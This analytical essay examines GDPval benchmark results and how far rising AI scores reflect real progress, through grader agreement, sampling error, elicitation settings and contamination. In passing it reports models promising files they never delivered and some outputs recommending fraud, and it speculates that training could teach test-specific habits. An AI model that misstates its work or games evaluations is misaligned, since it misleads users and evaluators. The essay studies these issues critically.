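The forecast about matching experts came true, by GDPval's measure, within eleven weeks and more than a year before its deadline. The forecast was worded "across many industries", but the December announcement gives only an average over the 44 occupations, which could hide occupations where experts still won easily. Still, with an average this far above parity, models must have passed parity in many occupations.

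GPT-5.2 Pro won 60% of its comparisons outright. That probably counts as frequently outperforming experts, in which case the forecast for the end of 2027 came true two years early. But GDPval's one-shot tasks are only part of what an expert does, and "many tasks" in the forecast may have meant more than written deliverables.

The forecast about eight-hour days concerns task length, so the GDPval scores do not test it. Starting from GPT-5's horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, reaching eight hours by the end of June 2026 would take a doubling every six months, slightly faster than METR's long-run rate. OpenAI's internal Expert-SWE test consists of coding tasks that the company estimates would take a person a median of 20 hours. In April 2026 OpenAI reported scores of 73.1% for GPT-5.5 and 68.5% for GPT-5.4. These scores suggest that the forecast was met in software about two months early, but the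 evidence is not strong, because Expert-SWE is private, the human times are estimates, and OpenAI published no rival's score on the test.

Patwardhan told TechCrunch in September 2025 that she, too, expected the trend to continue. Everyone who extrapolated publicly that month underestimated later GDPval scores, which is evidence against the critics who saw a plateau and against linear extrapolation as a good way to predict the scores.

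### A percentage has no natural unit

The rates so far are all in percentage points, and a point does not necessarily represent the same amount of progress everywhere on the scale. If OpenAI's straight line continued at 1.8 points a month, it would pass 100% in mid-2028, so it must eventually bend even if the models keep improving at the same pace.

One alternative is to work with odds, as Elo ratings do. An Elo rating is a score computed from pairwise wins and losses, in which the gap between two ratings predicts how often one side beats the other. Setting the human expert at zero, a model that succeeds in a share p of its comparisons gets

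R = 400 · log₁₀(p / (1 − p))

A rating of +400 means odds of ten to one in the model's favour, and −400 means ten to one against it. A 10-point rise in the percentage adds 123 rating points when it goes from 12.5% to 22.5%, 70 from 45% to 55%, and 210 from 85% to 95%.

With the expert at 0, the scores become about −338 for GPT-4o, −155 for o4-mini, −106 for o3, −78 for GPT-5, −17 for Claude Opus 4.1, +155 for GPT-5.2, +276 for GPT-5.4 and +300 for GPT-5.5. The score rose by about 232 points from GPT-4o to o3, which took eleven months, and by about the same amount from GPT-5 to GPT-5.2, which took four months.

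Another option is to measure the fraction by which the experts' share of outright wins shrinks each month. A drop from 60% to 30% then counts as the same progress as a drop from 20% to 10%.

| Step | Months | Percentage points a month | Rating points a month | Monthly fall in expert's wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o to o3 | 11.1 | 2.0 | 21 | 3% |
| o3 to GPT-5 | 3.7 | 1.0 | 8 | 2% |
| GPT-5 to GPT-5.2 | 4.1 | 7.8 | 56 | 16% |
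| GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4 | 2.8 | 4.4 | 44 | 18% |
| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 | 1.6 | 1.2 | 15 | 7% |

On every scale, GPT-5 improved only slightly on o3, and progress from GPT-5 to GPT-5.2 was much faster than any before it. The order of the models and the point at which one overtakes the expert are also the same on every scale.

The apparent slowdown between December and March does not hold on every scale. After GPT-5.2, the pace of improvement nearly halved in percentage points and fell by about a fifth in rating points, but it rose slightly when measured by the fraction of expert wins removed. GPT-5.5 looks like a slower step on all three scales, but its gain of 1.9 points over seven weeks is too small to support a firm conclusion.

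The size of the acceleration is also uncertain. Scores rose 4.3 times as fast from GPT-5 to GPT-5.2 as they had on average from GPT-4o to GPT-5 when measured in percentage points, and 3.2 times as fast in rating points. The speedup is smaller still if only outright wins count. GPT-5 won 35.5% of its comparisons outright and GPT-5.2 won 49.8%, which correspond to ratings of −104 and −1, a gain of 25 points a month. GPT-4o won at most 13.7% outright, a rating of −320 or lower, so the earlier pace was at least 15 points a month. Progress on this measure did not plateau, but it sped up by a factor of at most 1.7.

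Odds are also better for comparing GDPval with METR's chart. In METR's formula, the logarithm of the odds that a model succeeds at a task of a given length depends on the logarithm of the model's time horizon. If horizons double at a steady rate, then on a fixed set of tasks the rating should rise by roughly the same number of points each month, while the percentage follows an S-shaped curve that is steepest in the middle. Schrittwieser's claim that the two trends are alike therefore implies a straight line in rating points. The rating rose 21 points a month from GPT-4o to o3 and 24 from o3 to Opus 4.1, which is close to a straight line, though there are few data points. From o3 to GPT-5 it rose 8 points a month. After August the rating climbed much too fast to fit the same line.

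Ratings also assume that a single number can describe how strong a model is. A model that always beats concierges and always loses to film editors could have a 50% win rate and a rating of zero. It would improve by winning in one more occupation at a time, so the number of occupations in which it wins would be more informative than its overall odds of winning. The published averages can't show whether real models are closer to this case or to being equally strong in every occupation.

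### Sceptical readings of the same scores

GDPval gives some support to the August critics' view of GPT-5 itself. Marcus had called the model an incremental advance, and on this test it scored 3.8 points higher than o3 but lower than a rival's model released two days earlier. The later scores contradict the broader inference that a disappointing GPT-5 meant the whole field had stopped progressing.

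The most common doubt about the 2026 scores is that OpenAI designed the test and then reported that its own models were best. *OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro and GPT-5.4 Thinking challenge Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview*, an article on the site of the education company DeepLearning.AI, notes that GPT-5.4 ranks highest on OpenAI's internally developed benchmarks, "as you would expect". It still treats the scores as a sign that the models can solve hard problems in automating office work.

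A home advantage might explain OpenAI's lead, but it doesn't explain the rise in scores well, because Anthropic's models had the top score in September 2025 and have improved since. Claude Opus 4.7, from April 2026, scored 80.3%, which is 32.7 points more than Opus 4.1 scored about eight months earlier. That is a gain of nearly 4 points a month, or 31 rating points a month, well above the pace of OpenAI's own models up to GPT-5. Anthropic could also train for office work, and OpenAI had published the 220 tasks, so this is not a clean control. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored only 67.3% in the same April table, so the spread between companies is as large as several months of progress.

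heise online's *OpenAI introduces GPT-5.5* objects that OpenAI's launch figures are of limited use for comparing companies, because several of its benchmarks include no competing models. This applies with full force to Expert-SWE, on which GPT-5.5 competed only with its own predecessor. GDPval is one of the better cases, since OpenAI did report rivals' scores there.

GDPval scores also rose faster than coding scores, though they should have risen more slowly if Newport were right that the supposed stall came from companies only polishing particular skills. On SWE-Bench Pro, a set of software engineering problems, OpenAI's scores rose from 50.8% for GPT-5.1 to 58.6% for GPT-5.5. GDPval scores rose from 38.8% to 84.9% between August and April.

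This weakens Newport's argument less than it first appears to. OpenAI wrote that for GPT-5.4 it had focused particularly on spreadsheets, presentations and documents, the types of file that many GDPval tasks require. The company may have found that it could polish its models' office work too, and that nobody had tried very hard to do so before.

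## How much the scores depend on graders, file formats and sample size

OpenAI's best GDPval score rose by 32 points between August and December 2025, but by only 3.8 points between o3 and GPT-5. The smaller gain could be luck, depending on how many tasks the graders judge and how consistently they judge them. The larger gain is too big for that, but how to interpret it depends on what the graders reward.

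### How often two graders agree

Patwardhan and colleagues had three experts judge each model deliverable, so they could check how often two experts reached the same verdict. They code a verdict H as 1 if the grader prefers the model's deliverable, 0 if the grader prefers the human expert's, and 0.5 for a tie. Inter-rater agreement is then

A = E[1 − |H₁ − H₂|]

where E is the average over pairs of graders who judged the same deliverable. Two identical verdicts count as 1, opposite verdicts as 0, and a tie paired with a win or a loss as 0.5. The average was 70.8%. It leaves out 12 of the 220 tasks, which their automated grader could not handle reliably.

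Some of this agreement is due to chance. Graders gave GPT-5 a win or tie in 39% of comparisons, and two graders giving verdicts at random in that proportion would still agree 52% of the time. For GPT-4o, which won or tied 12.5% of comparisons, they would agree 78% of the time. Patwardhan and colleagues chose not to use Cohen's kappa or similar statistics, which correct for chance, because their scores are ordered, with a tie halfway between a loss and a win. But versions of these statistics exist for ordered scores, and one would have helped here. Agreement was highest for the weakest models. Patwardhan and colleagues attribute this to graders more easily telling those models' work from an expert's. That is plausible, but chance agreement also rises when nearly every verdict favors the expert.

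### What the scores would be if disagreement were error

Suppose that every comparison has a right answer, that graders never call ties, and that each grader independently gets the answer wrong with the same probability e. Two graders agree when both are right or both are wrong:

A = (1 − e)² + e²

With A at 70.8%, e is about 18%, so roughly one verdict in six is wrong. These errors do not cancel out in the win rate. If a model deserves to win a share q of its comparisons, graders will record a share

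m = q(1 − e) + (1 − q)e

Solving for the true rate q gives q = (m − e)/(1 − 2e), where m is the measured rate and e is the graders' error rate. GPT-5's true rate is then about 33%, compared with a measured 39%, and GPT-5.2's is about 82%, compared with a measured 71%. Random errors pull every score towards 50%, so on these assumptions the true rise was 49 percentage points, compared with a measured rise of 32.

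The correction fails for GPT-4o, because its measured 12.5% would mean an impossible true rate of −8%. Under these assumptions, even a model that never deserved to win would score 18%, because graders would pick it by mistake that often. Their error rate on GPT-4o's work must therefore have been at most 12.5%, which would put their agreement on it at 78% or more. The error rate probably depends on how close the two deliverables are, since it is much easier to notice a missing spreadsheet than to choose between two competent reports.

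For the same reason, the 82% for GPT-5.2 is only an illustration. The agreement rate comes from 2025 models up to GPT-5, and graders called a tie in 21% of GPT-5.2's comparisons. OpenAI's "no ties" scores fit the assumptions a little better. They rise 24 points, from 37.1% to 61.0%, and after the correction they rise 37 points, from 30% to 67%.

Graders may also disagree because of taste rather than error. One lawyer likes a short memo and another a thorough one, and both are competent. If disagreement is mostly taste, the measured 39% needs no correction, because it is how often a randomly chosen professional would be at least as happy with GPT-5's work. If it is mostly error, OpenAI could cut the error rate from 18% to about 8% at no cost by taking the majority verdict of the three graders.

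On either reading, random disagreement can hide progress, but only a drift in graders' standards from one round to the next could create the appearance of it. The jump in ties between GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 raises the possibility of such drift, but scores rose so much that drift is unlikely to be the main cause.

### The margin of error on 220 tasks

For a win-or-tie rate p from n independent comparisons, the usual 95% margin of error is

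margin = 1.96 · √(p(1 − p)/n)

OpenAI made nine comparisons on each of 220 tasks. If all 1,980 were independent, GPT-5's 39% score would have a margin of error of about ±2 points. But the nine comparisons on a task share one request and one human deliverable, so they are not fully independent. If the nine gave no more information than a single comparison, the margin would be about ±6 points.

The agreement rate helps to narrow this range. For GPT-5, 71% is about 39% of the way from chance agreement (52%) to perfect agreement, and that fraction is the correlation ρ between two verdicts on the same deliverable. Nine verdicts with correlation ρ are worth

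9 / (1 + 8ρ)

independent ones, or about 2.2 when ρ is 0.39. The margin is then ±4.3 points. This is probably too wide, because the nine verdicts cover three separate attempts by the model, and verdicts on different attempts should be less alike than verdicts on the same one. If different attempts were completely unrelated, nine verdicts would be worth about five and the margin would be ±2.9. A reasonable figure for GPT-5 is therefore ±3 to ±4 points, assuming that agreement on its work was close to the average.

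Patwardhan and colleagues say they report results with confidence intervals, but their text gives no margin for any model's win rate. For their charts of grader agreement, they describe resampling the verdicts on each deliverable and recomputing the average many times. This holds the tasks fixed, so the intervals reflect chance differences in which graders took part but not in which tasks were included. Applied to GPT-5's win rate, this method would give a margin of less than ±2 points. *MKA* (2026), another benchmark of professional work, uses GDPval's agreement formula but computes its intervals by resampling whole tasks, which is better for estimating how a model would do on work outside the test.

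### The gap between o3 and GPT-5

The margin on a difference between two models is

√(a² + b² − 2r·a·b)

where a and b are the models' own margins and r is the correlation between their results from task to task. If r were zero, the margin on the 3.8-point gap between o3 and GPT-5 would be ±4 to ±6 points. But both models attempted the same tasks and faced the same human deliverables, so a task that was easy for o3 was probably easy for GPT-5 too, and the shared luck drops out of the comparison. With margins of about ±4 for each model and r at 0.5, the margin on the difference is ±4.2. It falls below 3.8 only if r is above 0.6. OpenAI could calculate r from its own verdicts.

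GPT-5 was probably better than o3 on these tasks, but the gap is about the smallest that 220 tasks can detect. With a margin of about ±4 points, the true gain could be anywhere from nothing to nearly 8 points. Over just under four months, that is between zero and 2 points a month, and the upper end matches the pace between GPT-4o and o3. So the flattening that critics and defenders argued about in the autumn of 2025 may not have happened, even among OpenAI's models.

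The gains of 22.7 points from GPT-4o to o3 and 32 points from GPT-5 to GPT-5.2 are far too large to be sampling error, since even the widest margin on a difference is about ±9 points. Claude Opus 4.1's 8.6-point lead over GPT-5 is probably real too. The 1.9-point gain from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 is not distinguishable from zero, because the margin on that difference would be ±2.3 points even if all the comparisons were independent.

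### Why five tasks cannot rank an occupation

Patwardhan and colleagues also give a win rate for each of the 44 occupations, based on five tasks. A model with a 40% chance of winning any task, judged once per task, would have a 9% chance of winning at least four of the five tasks in a given occupation and an 8% chance of winning none. On average, it would seem to beat the experts easily in about four of the 44 occupations and seem useless in three or four, even though it is equally good at all of them.

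Nine comparisons per task reduce the chance differences between occupations' scores but don't eliminate them. If the nine are worth two to five independent comparisons, the model would typically score 60% to 70% in its best occupation and 10% to 20% in its worst. Readers of a chart of these scores would naturally look for reasons why AI is good at one job and bad at another, even though the differences came from chance.

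Patwardhan and colleagues observe that some occupations have low win rates for every model, while several models come near parity in others. Within each occupation, all the models faced the same five tasks and the same five human deliverables, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. If one occupation's experts happened to submit weak work, every model would look good there.

The usual formula for the margin of error also stops working with so few tasks. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova argue in the position paper *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that the standard method is fine for thousands of examples but fails on smaller, specialised tests. If a model wins none of five tasks, for example, the formula gives a margin of zero around its 0% win rate, while an exact calculation allows a true win rate as high as 52%.

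Researchers who reuse GDPval sometimes use even fewer tasks. *Scaling Verifiable Environments for Long-horizon Work Agents* (2026) excludes 19 tasks that involve media such as audio and video. At least three of them are for audio and video technicians, which leaves that occupation with two tasks or fewer.

Sector scores are somewhat more reliable than occupation scores because each sector has 25 tasks, or 20 in retail trade. The margin of error on a sector's score is roughly ±9 to ±15 points, so large differences between sectors are probably meaningful, but their exact order is not. Even with the full set of 1,320 tasks, about 30 per occupation, each occupation's score would have a margin of around ±10 points.

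### File types and the suspicion that layout wins

Models did much worse when the deliverable was plain text. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* (2025), Claude Opus 4.1 had a win rate of 14% on plain text, against 46% on PDFs, 45% on spreadsheets, 48% on slides and 50% on all other formats. GPT-5's win rate was 22% on plain text, 36% on spreadsheets and 49% on other formats.

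The Decoder suspects that graders were responding to layout. A neat PDF can win points even if its content is no better, and plain text removes that advantage. The first version of the GDPval paper suggested the same, calling plain text "more of a measure of pure textual intelligence", but Patwardhan and colleagues removed that phrase from the October version. Both versions note another possible explanation: the occupations and tasks that call for plain text tend to differ from those that call for files. If text tasks are largely, say, delicate messages to customers, models may lose because the writing is hard to get right.

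The low scores on plain text could come from differences in occupations or in skill at making files. Comparing the two models separates these explanations better, because they did the same tasks. Opus 4.1 beat GPT-5 by 9 points on spreadsheets and trailed it by 8 on plain text. A difference in skill at making files can explain this reversal, but a difference in occupations can't. Patwardhan and colleagues also credit Opus 4.1 with better formatting and slide layout.

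This test rests on very few tasks. Opus 4.1's overall rate was 47.6%, and none of its file types scored above 50%. If the rates by file type include ties, as the overall rate does, plain text can account for at most about 15 of the 220 tasks, because a larger share at 14% would have pulled the overall rate below 47.6%. On 15 tasks, the margin of error is around ±10 points, so GPT-5's 8-point lead on text could be chance. The gap of more than 30 points between Opus 4.1's scores on text and on other file types is too large to be chance, but both explanations account for it.

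Text tasks are a small share of the total, so excluding them would raise Opus 4.1's overall score by only about 2 points. The split by file type does not answer the important question of how much of the models' 45% to 50% score on files is due to appearance. Someone could test this by putting the text of both deliverables into the same plain template and having graders judge them again.

### Why the models lost

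The graders' written justifications for their choices are more direct evidence. Patwardhan and colleagues read some of them, chose three broad categories, and used an AI model to sort all the justifications into those categories. The table gives each kind of failure as a share of all comparisons, calculated by adding up the shares for the paper's more specific labels.

| Reason for the loss | Claude Opus 4.1 | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Grok 4 |
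|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did not follow instructions | 8.5% | 10.0% | 23.4% | 22.6% |
| Formatting, including unusable files | 3.5% | 5.9% | 6.0% | 9.0% |
| Factual errors | 2.7% | 2.2% | 3.4% | 3.2% |
| All labelled losses | 14.8% | 18.1% | 32.9% | 34.8% |

For all four models, the most common named reason for losing was failure to follow instructions, which includes leaving out a requested file, section or chart, and using the wrong format. Gemini and Grok left out a requested deliverable in 6% to 8% of comparisons, and often promised a file they did not provide. Such failures do not concern appearance, so they are evidence against layout as the main explanation for who won.

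OpenAI changed its account of why GPT-5 lost. In the September and October versions of the paper, it attributed the losses mainly to formatting errors and reported that GPT-5 had the fewest problems with instructions. The table contradicts both claims. GPT-5 lost more often because of instructions than because of formatting, and Opus 4.1 had fewer problems with instructions. Patwardhan and colleagues' poster makes a milder claim that is supported, that GPT-5's losses were "more concentrated in formatting issues". Formatting makes up about a third of GPT-5's labelled losses and a quarter or less of those of Opus 4.1 and Gemini.

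Most losses have no label, though. GPT-5 lost 61% of its comparisons, and the table accounts for only 18 of those 61 points. According to the October version, labels were left blank when the grader's reasoning was unclear. The unexplained 70% of GPT-5's losses may include many cases where the expert's version was only slightly better or nicer to look at, and the grader did not name a specific fault.

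Factual errors may also be less rare than they appear in the table, which includes only those that a grader noticed and wrote about. Graders took 109 minutes on average the first time they judged a given task, enough to read a report carefully but not to redo a week of analysis. A reader can easily miss a wrong figure in a well-formatted spreadsheet, whereas missing sections and broken tables are easy to see.

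*Scaling Verifiable Environments for Long-horizon Work Agents* reports that 371 of GDPval's rubric criteria concern visual or layout quality, apparently about 4% of the total. Formatting, however, made up about a third of the labelled reasons for rejecting GPT-5's work. Part of this gap is natural, since experts writing criteria in advance are unlikely to specify that text should not run off the page. Still, it suggests that graders who compare two finished files give appearance more weight than a checklist does.

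### Longer tasks

The headline win rate gives a half-hour task the same weight as a 100-hour one. Since win rates fell steadily as tasks got longer, this overstates how much work the models can do. Based on the published averages and quartiles of task times, the longest quarter of the tasks contains more than half of all the hours, so a win rate weighted by hours would have been lower.

The decline in scores on longer tasks could have several causes, some of which also complicate the comparison by file type. Long tasks may come from different occupations and involve different files. They also give a model more chances to leave something out, and omissions were a leading reason models lost.

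OpenAI's launch figures for later models are single averages, so it is unclear whether the gains after August 2025 came from short tasks or long ones. The difference matters because improving mainly on one-hour tasks is a different kind of progress from catching up on week-long projects.

### How bad the losses were

A loss only means that the grader preferred the expert's deliverable. Patwardhan and colleagues had other experts from the same occupations rate GPT-5's losing deliverables. They rated about 48% acceptable but weaker than the expert's, and about 29% bad or catastrophic. The catastrophic ones, roughly 3% of all the losing deliverables, were harmful or dangerously wrong, such as an incorrect diagnosis or a recommendation to commit fraud. In the remaining 23%, the new rater, unlike the original grader, preferred the model's deliverable.

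Patwardhan and colleagues note that the 23% of GPT-5's losses that a second round of experts overturned roughly corresponds to the agreement rate, and the match is closer than it looks. If two graders disagree on 29% of comparisons, half of those disagreements begin with a loss for the model. These make up 14.6% of all comparisons, or 24% of the 61% that GPT-5 lost. The experts overturned about as many losses as the agreement rate predicts, even though the researchers had presented the deliverables to them as failures.

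GPT-5's work was unfit for use in about 18% of all its comparisons, including about 2% where it was catastrophic. If every win and tie was usable, about 82% of its deliverables were usable, more than twice its headline rate. That assumption is generous, because poor work can still beat a worse human deliverable. Nobody rated the experts' losing deliverables in the same way, so there is no human rate of such failures for comparison.

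This makes the rise in scores harder to interpret. GPT-5 lost about 29% of its comparisons with acceptable work. A later model that turned all of those narrow losses into narrow wins would score 68%, close to GPT-5.2's 70.9%, without producing any fewer unusable deliverables. GPT-5.2 may well have produced fewer, but its win-or-tie rate doesn't establish that. GPT-5.5 must have improved on GPT-5's 18% rate of losing with unusable work, because it lost only 15% of its comparisons. The 2% rate of catastrophic results could still have stayed the same throughout, and it may matter most to a nurse or a lawyer.

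### One expert per task

Having a second expert complete each task would show how much the scores depend on which expert's work the models are compared with. If the second expert matched or beat the first 60% of the time, a typical professional would score 60%, and evaluators could use that figure as parity instead of estimating it from the share of ties.

Wei, Paskov and colleagues argue in *Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency* that claims about AI matching people need better-documented human comparisons than evaluators usually provide. GDPval does fairly well by this standard. Patwardhan and colleagues describe how they recruited, paid and trained their experts, and none of the researchers served as an expert or a grader. They also disclose that they occasionally paid bonuses to speed up the work, subject to quality checks, which may have made some experts hurry.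 They did not randomise the order of items. If this includes the order in which graders saw the deliverables, a tendency to favour the first file could have shifted the scores.

The paper went through peer review for ICLR 2026, a major machine learning conference, but reviewers do not regrade deliverables. Outsiders can rerun models on the tasks because OpenAI published the prompts and reference files. Developers can also study those tasks, so a model may do better on them than on similar work it has never seen. The margins of error above do not account for this, because they assume that the 220 tasks are a fair sample of similar work.

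## How much of the rise came from settings, tools and targeted training

A model's GDPval score depends partly on the testers' choice of prompt, tools, number of attempts and reasoning effort, a setting for how much the model works through a problem before it answers. Adjusting these to get a model's best performance is called elicitation. If testers elicit a newer model better than they did its predecessor, part of the rise in scores comes from the better elicitation.

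### More reasoning

Patwardhan and colleagues ran o3 and GPT-5 at low, medium and high reasoning effort. More effort raised o3's win rate by up to 4.3 percentage points and GPT-5's by up to 6.1. Both maximum gains are larger than the 3.8-point gap between the two models' headline scores.

The paper's charts label the headline model "GPT-5 high". If its low and high settings differ by 6.1 points, GPT-5 at low effort would score about 33%, below o3's headline 35.2%. Someone who compared GPT-5 at low effort with o3 at high effort would have concluded that OpenAI's models had got worse. At matching settings, GPT-5 leads by about 2 points at low effort and 3.8 at high effort, assuming o3's headline score also comes from high effort.

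The margin of error on such differences is about ±4 points, so the figures are imprecise. But more effort helped both models, so the gains are less likely to be due to chance.

### A prompt for checking the pages

Over half of the PDFs that GPT-5 made contained black squares, and 86% of its PowerPoint files had egregious formatting errors. Patwardhan and colleagues wrote a long prompt to fix such faults. It banned a special hyphen that some computers display badly, which was probably one source of the squares, and told GPT-5 to use common fonts. Before submitting, GPT-5 had to turn every page or slide into an image, look for cut-off or overlapping text, and compare its files with the request. The prompt also told GPT-5 to treat every formatting error as a major issue that it needed to fix.

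They also let GPT-5 fetch material from the internet and had it attempt each task four times. Another copy of GPT-5 then picked the best attempt.

The black squares disappeared, and serious slide errors fell from 86% to 64%. The model inspected images of its own work in 97% of cases, up from 15%. Its win rate rose by 5 percentage points.

Patwardhan and colleagues credit the prompt with this gain, but they changed the prompt, the internet access and the number of attempts at the same time, so their separate effects are unknown. If GPT-5 had an independent 39% chance of winning on each attempt, and the judge always recognised a winner, the best of four would win 86% of the time. The actual gain was only 5 points, including any effect of the prompt. Either GPT-5 mostly succeeds and fails on the same tasks every time, or it is bad at telling which of its attempts an expert would prefer.

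The experiment also offers some evidence against the suspicion that layout decides the scores. Graders gave formatting as their reason for rejecting GPT-5's work in 5.9% of comparisons, and fixing much of the formatting raised its score by about that many points. If layout had also caused most of the unexplained losses, the gain should have been larger. This is only suggestive, because most of the slide decks still had serious errors.

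### Shorter prompts

In another experiment the researchers cut GPT-5's prompts to 42% of their original length on average, counted in tokens, the fragments of words that models process. They removed hints about where to find data in the reference files, how to approach the problem and how to format the result. Expert graders rated GPT-5's work lower, and the model struggled in particular to work out the missing context.

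The scores from this experiment cannot be compared with the headline 39%, because the researchers ran it on an earlier version of the gold subset. A win rate depends on the tasks and the human deliverables, so a comparison across versions would mix the effects of shorter prompts and different tasks. Only a comparison with full prompts on the same older version isolates the effect of the missing context.

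Even that comparison may understate GPT-5's ability, because the expert who made the competing deliverable knew the full request. If graders judged both deliverables by the full request, GPT-5 lost points for failing to guess the missing details, where a colleague would have asked for them. Some later tests require the model to find its own context. The experiment also covers only GPT-5, and a measure of progress would need to show whether newer models' scores drop less when the prompt is short.

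OpenAI's announcement describes the same finding in reverse, as a gain from "giving richer task context". It also lists gains from increasing model size among its controlled experiments. The paper's own list covers effort, prompting, context and scaffolding (the tools and procedures around a model), but not size. The closest published comparison on size is between o4-mini and o3, which scored 6.1 points apart.

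### Consumer apps and a prepared workspace

OpenAI used different setups for different companies' models. Its own models had web search, a tool for running code, and a workspace with many preinstalled software libraries, including some for slides, maps and engineering drawings. Patwardhan and colleagues ran Claude, Gemini and Grok through the companies' consumer interfaces, though the paper's first version mentioned this only for Claude. They explain that the rivals' programming interfaces handled files less reliably, and that they wanted to include Claude's new feature for creating files.

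This is a reasonable way to give each model a fair chance, but it compares products as much as models. Patwardhan and colleagues' table of capabilities lists no document formats among the outputs of Gemini or Grok, the two models that often failed to deliver files they had promised. GPT-5's entry lists only text, but GPT-5 could make files with the code tool. Some of Gemini's and Grok's losses were therefore probably due more to the limits of their apps in September 2025 than to the models' ability to do the work.

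The claim that the best score from any company kept rising through the summer of 2025 depends on Claude Opus 4.1's 8.6-point lead over GPT-5, which was measured under unequal conditions. With the checking prompt and its extras, GPT-5 would have scored about 44%, less than 4 points behind. Opus 4.1 might have gained from a similar prompt, so this doesn't prove that the lead came from the setup, but ordinary changes in setup could produce a lead of about this size. OpenAI's own series from GPT-4o to GPT-5 is better evidence that the models themselves improved, because OpenAI gave all four the same tools.

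### What OpenAI disclosed about later models

OpenAI's launch announcements describe the conditions of later GDPval runs in much less detail than the paper does.

| Model | Reasoning effort | Tools | Graders | Win-or-tie rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | High | Web search, code tool, preinstalled libraries | Human experts | 39.0% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | "Heavy", the maximum in ChatGPT Pro | New ChatGPT tools that GPT-5 lacked | "Expert human judges" | 70.9% |
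| GPT-5.3-Codex | xhigh | "Custom skills" like those for earlier results | Not stated | 70.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | xhigh | Not stated | Not stated | 83.0% |

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex* (2026) mentions the "custom skills". A skill is a package of instructions, sometimes with programs, that a model loads for a particular kind of job, such as making a spreadsheet. OpenAI wrote that these skills were similar to those "used for our previous GDPval results", so GPT-5.2 presumably had similar ones, though the December announcement mentioned only new tools. OpenAI did not describe the skills, which could be anything from a short checklist to a detailed procedure for each type of file.

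OpenAI's September experiments give a rough idea of how much the setup could matter. The prompt, internet access and best-of-four selection together added 5 points. GPT-5.2 scored 32 points more than GPT-5, so the new tools, skills and heavier effort would have to add more than six times as much to explain the whole jump. That seems unlikely, but it is possible because specialised skills could help much more than a general prompt.

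A direct test would be to run GPT-5 with December's tools and skills. OpenAI published no such run, which is unfortunate because this is the largest jump in the series and the one where the conditions changed most.

Comparing GPT-5.3-Codex with GPT-5.2 comes closer to a controlled test. GPT-5.3-Codex was run with similar skills and a higher effort setting, and it got exactly the same GDPval score. In the eight weeks between the two models, scores on terminal coding and computer use rose a lot.

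Higher effort settings probably explain little of the next rise, from 70.9% to 83.0%. OpenAI ran GPT-5.4 at xhigh and GPT-5.2 at the slightly lower "heavy" setting, but GPT-5.3-Codex, run at xhigh, had scored no higher than GPT-5.2. GPT-5.4 Pro, the slower version, scored a point below the standard one. By the spring of 2026, more computation seems to have stopped helping on these tasks. Training probably accounts for most of the 12-point rise, although OpenAI had also updated its spreadsheet and presentation skills by then.

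Another benchmark in the same announcement shows how much a setting can affect a score. OSWorld-Verified tests whether a model can operate a desktop computer from screenshots. OpenAI reported 64.7% for GPT-5.3-Codex in February and 74.0% for the same model in March, after introducing an option that keeps screenshots at their original resolution. GPT-5.4 scored 75.0%, 1 point above its predecessor's score with the new option. The gain would have looked like about 10 points if OpenAI had left the old score in the table, as it had with GPT-5's GDPval score in December.

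### Learning office work or learning the test

OpenAI has also tried training for GDPval directly. According to its September announcement, it "incrementally trained" an experimental, internal version of GPT-5 to see whether the score would improve, and it did. The announcement does not include the size of the gain or the tasks used in training.

This kind of practice could teach a model office work. A model that has attempted thousands of assignments like the golf-club procedure may learn to include every section the client asked for, or to notice when totals on different sheets don't match. Clients would value these skills as much as graders would.

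The same practice could also teach the model habits specific to the test. It might learn that GDPval's graders like an executive summary, or that pointing out an ambiguous request never helps its score, since nobody is there to answer. In the extreme case, it would learn the 220 tasks themselves. Both kinds of learning raise the score, and they usually happen together.

A rival's model trained on the 220 published tasks should do noticeably better on them than on the 1,100 that OpenAI kept private. This check does not work for OpenAI's own models, because OpenAI has all 1,320 tasks. A better check for them would use new tasks, written outside the company and judged by new graders. If OpenAI's models learned office work in general and not just these tasks, they should keep most of their lead over older models on the new ones.

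OpenAI did something similar in cybersecurity when it tested how well GPT-6 Astra, its 2026 flagship, could turn software vulnerabilities into working attacks. Because the model might have seen the historical vulnerabilities in the benchmark, OpenAI built a new version using vulnerabilities from the previous three months. Evaluators could do the same for accounting or nursing tasks, but it would cost far more because professionals would have to write and grade them.

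In the meantime, other tests of similar work offer a partial check. The scores in OpenAI's GPT-5.4 announcement fit its stated focus on office files:

| Test | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment banking spreadsheets (OpenAI's internal test) | 68.4% | 87.3% | +18.9 |
| GDPval | 70.9% | 83.0% | +12.1 |
| OfficeQA (questions about office documents) | 63.1% | 68.1% | +5.0 |
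| FinanceAgent v1.1 (financial research) | 59.5% | 56.0% | −3.5 |

Scores rose most on tasks that require a polished file, and rose little or fell on tasks that require finding an answer. In a separate comparison, human raters preferred GPT-5.4's presentations to GPT-5.2's 68% of the time, which OpenAI attributed partly to stronger aesthetics. The banking test contains different tasks from GDPval, so GPT-5.4 cannot simply have memorised GDPval. But OpenAI wrote both tests, and similar work scores well on both. GPT-5.4 most likely got better at a real but fairly narrow skill, making good office files from complete instructions.

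### Did publishing the tasks contaminate the test?

A test is contaminated when a model has been exposed to its questions or answers beforehand. Models released after September 2025 could in principle have been trained on GDPval's 220 public tasks.

The dates are somewhat reassuring for the models of that winter. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex*, the company's reference page for that model, lists a knowledge cutoff of 31 August 2025, meaning that its general training text ends almost four weeks before OpenAI published the tasks. But a developer could still train a model on chosen tasks after the cutoff, and OpenAI did not need the public copy to do so.

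Models with web access could also find material about the test while taking it. For BrowseComp, a test of searching the web, OpenAI blocked sites that contain the benchmark's answers, and it blocked more of them for GPT-5.4. OpenAI mentions no such precaution in the note under GPT-5.4's GDPval score. The risk seems smaller for GDPval, because the published prompts and files contain only what the model receives anyway. Finding the rubrics would help a model more, since they list what a good deliverable should contain, and researchers outside OpenAI have since analysed them.

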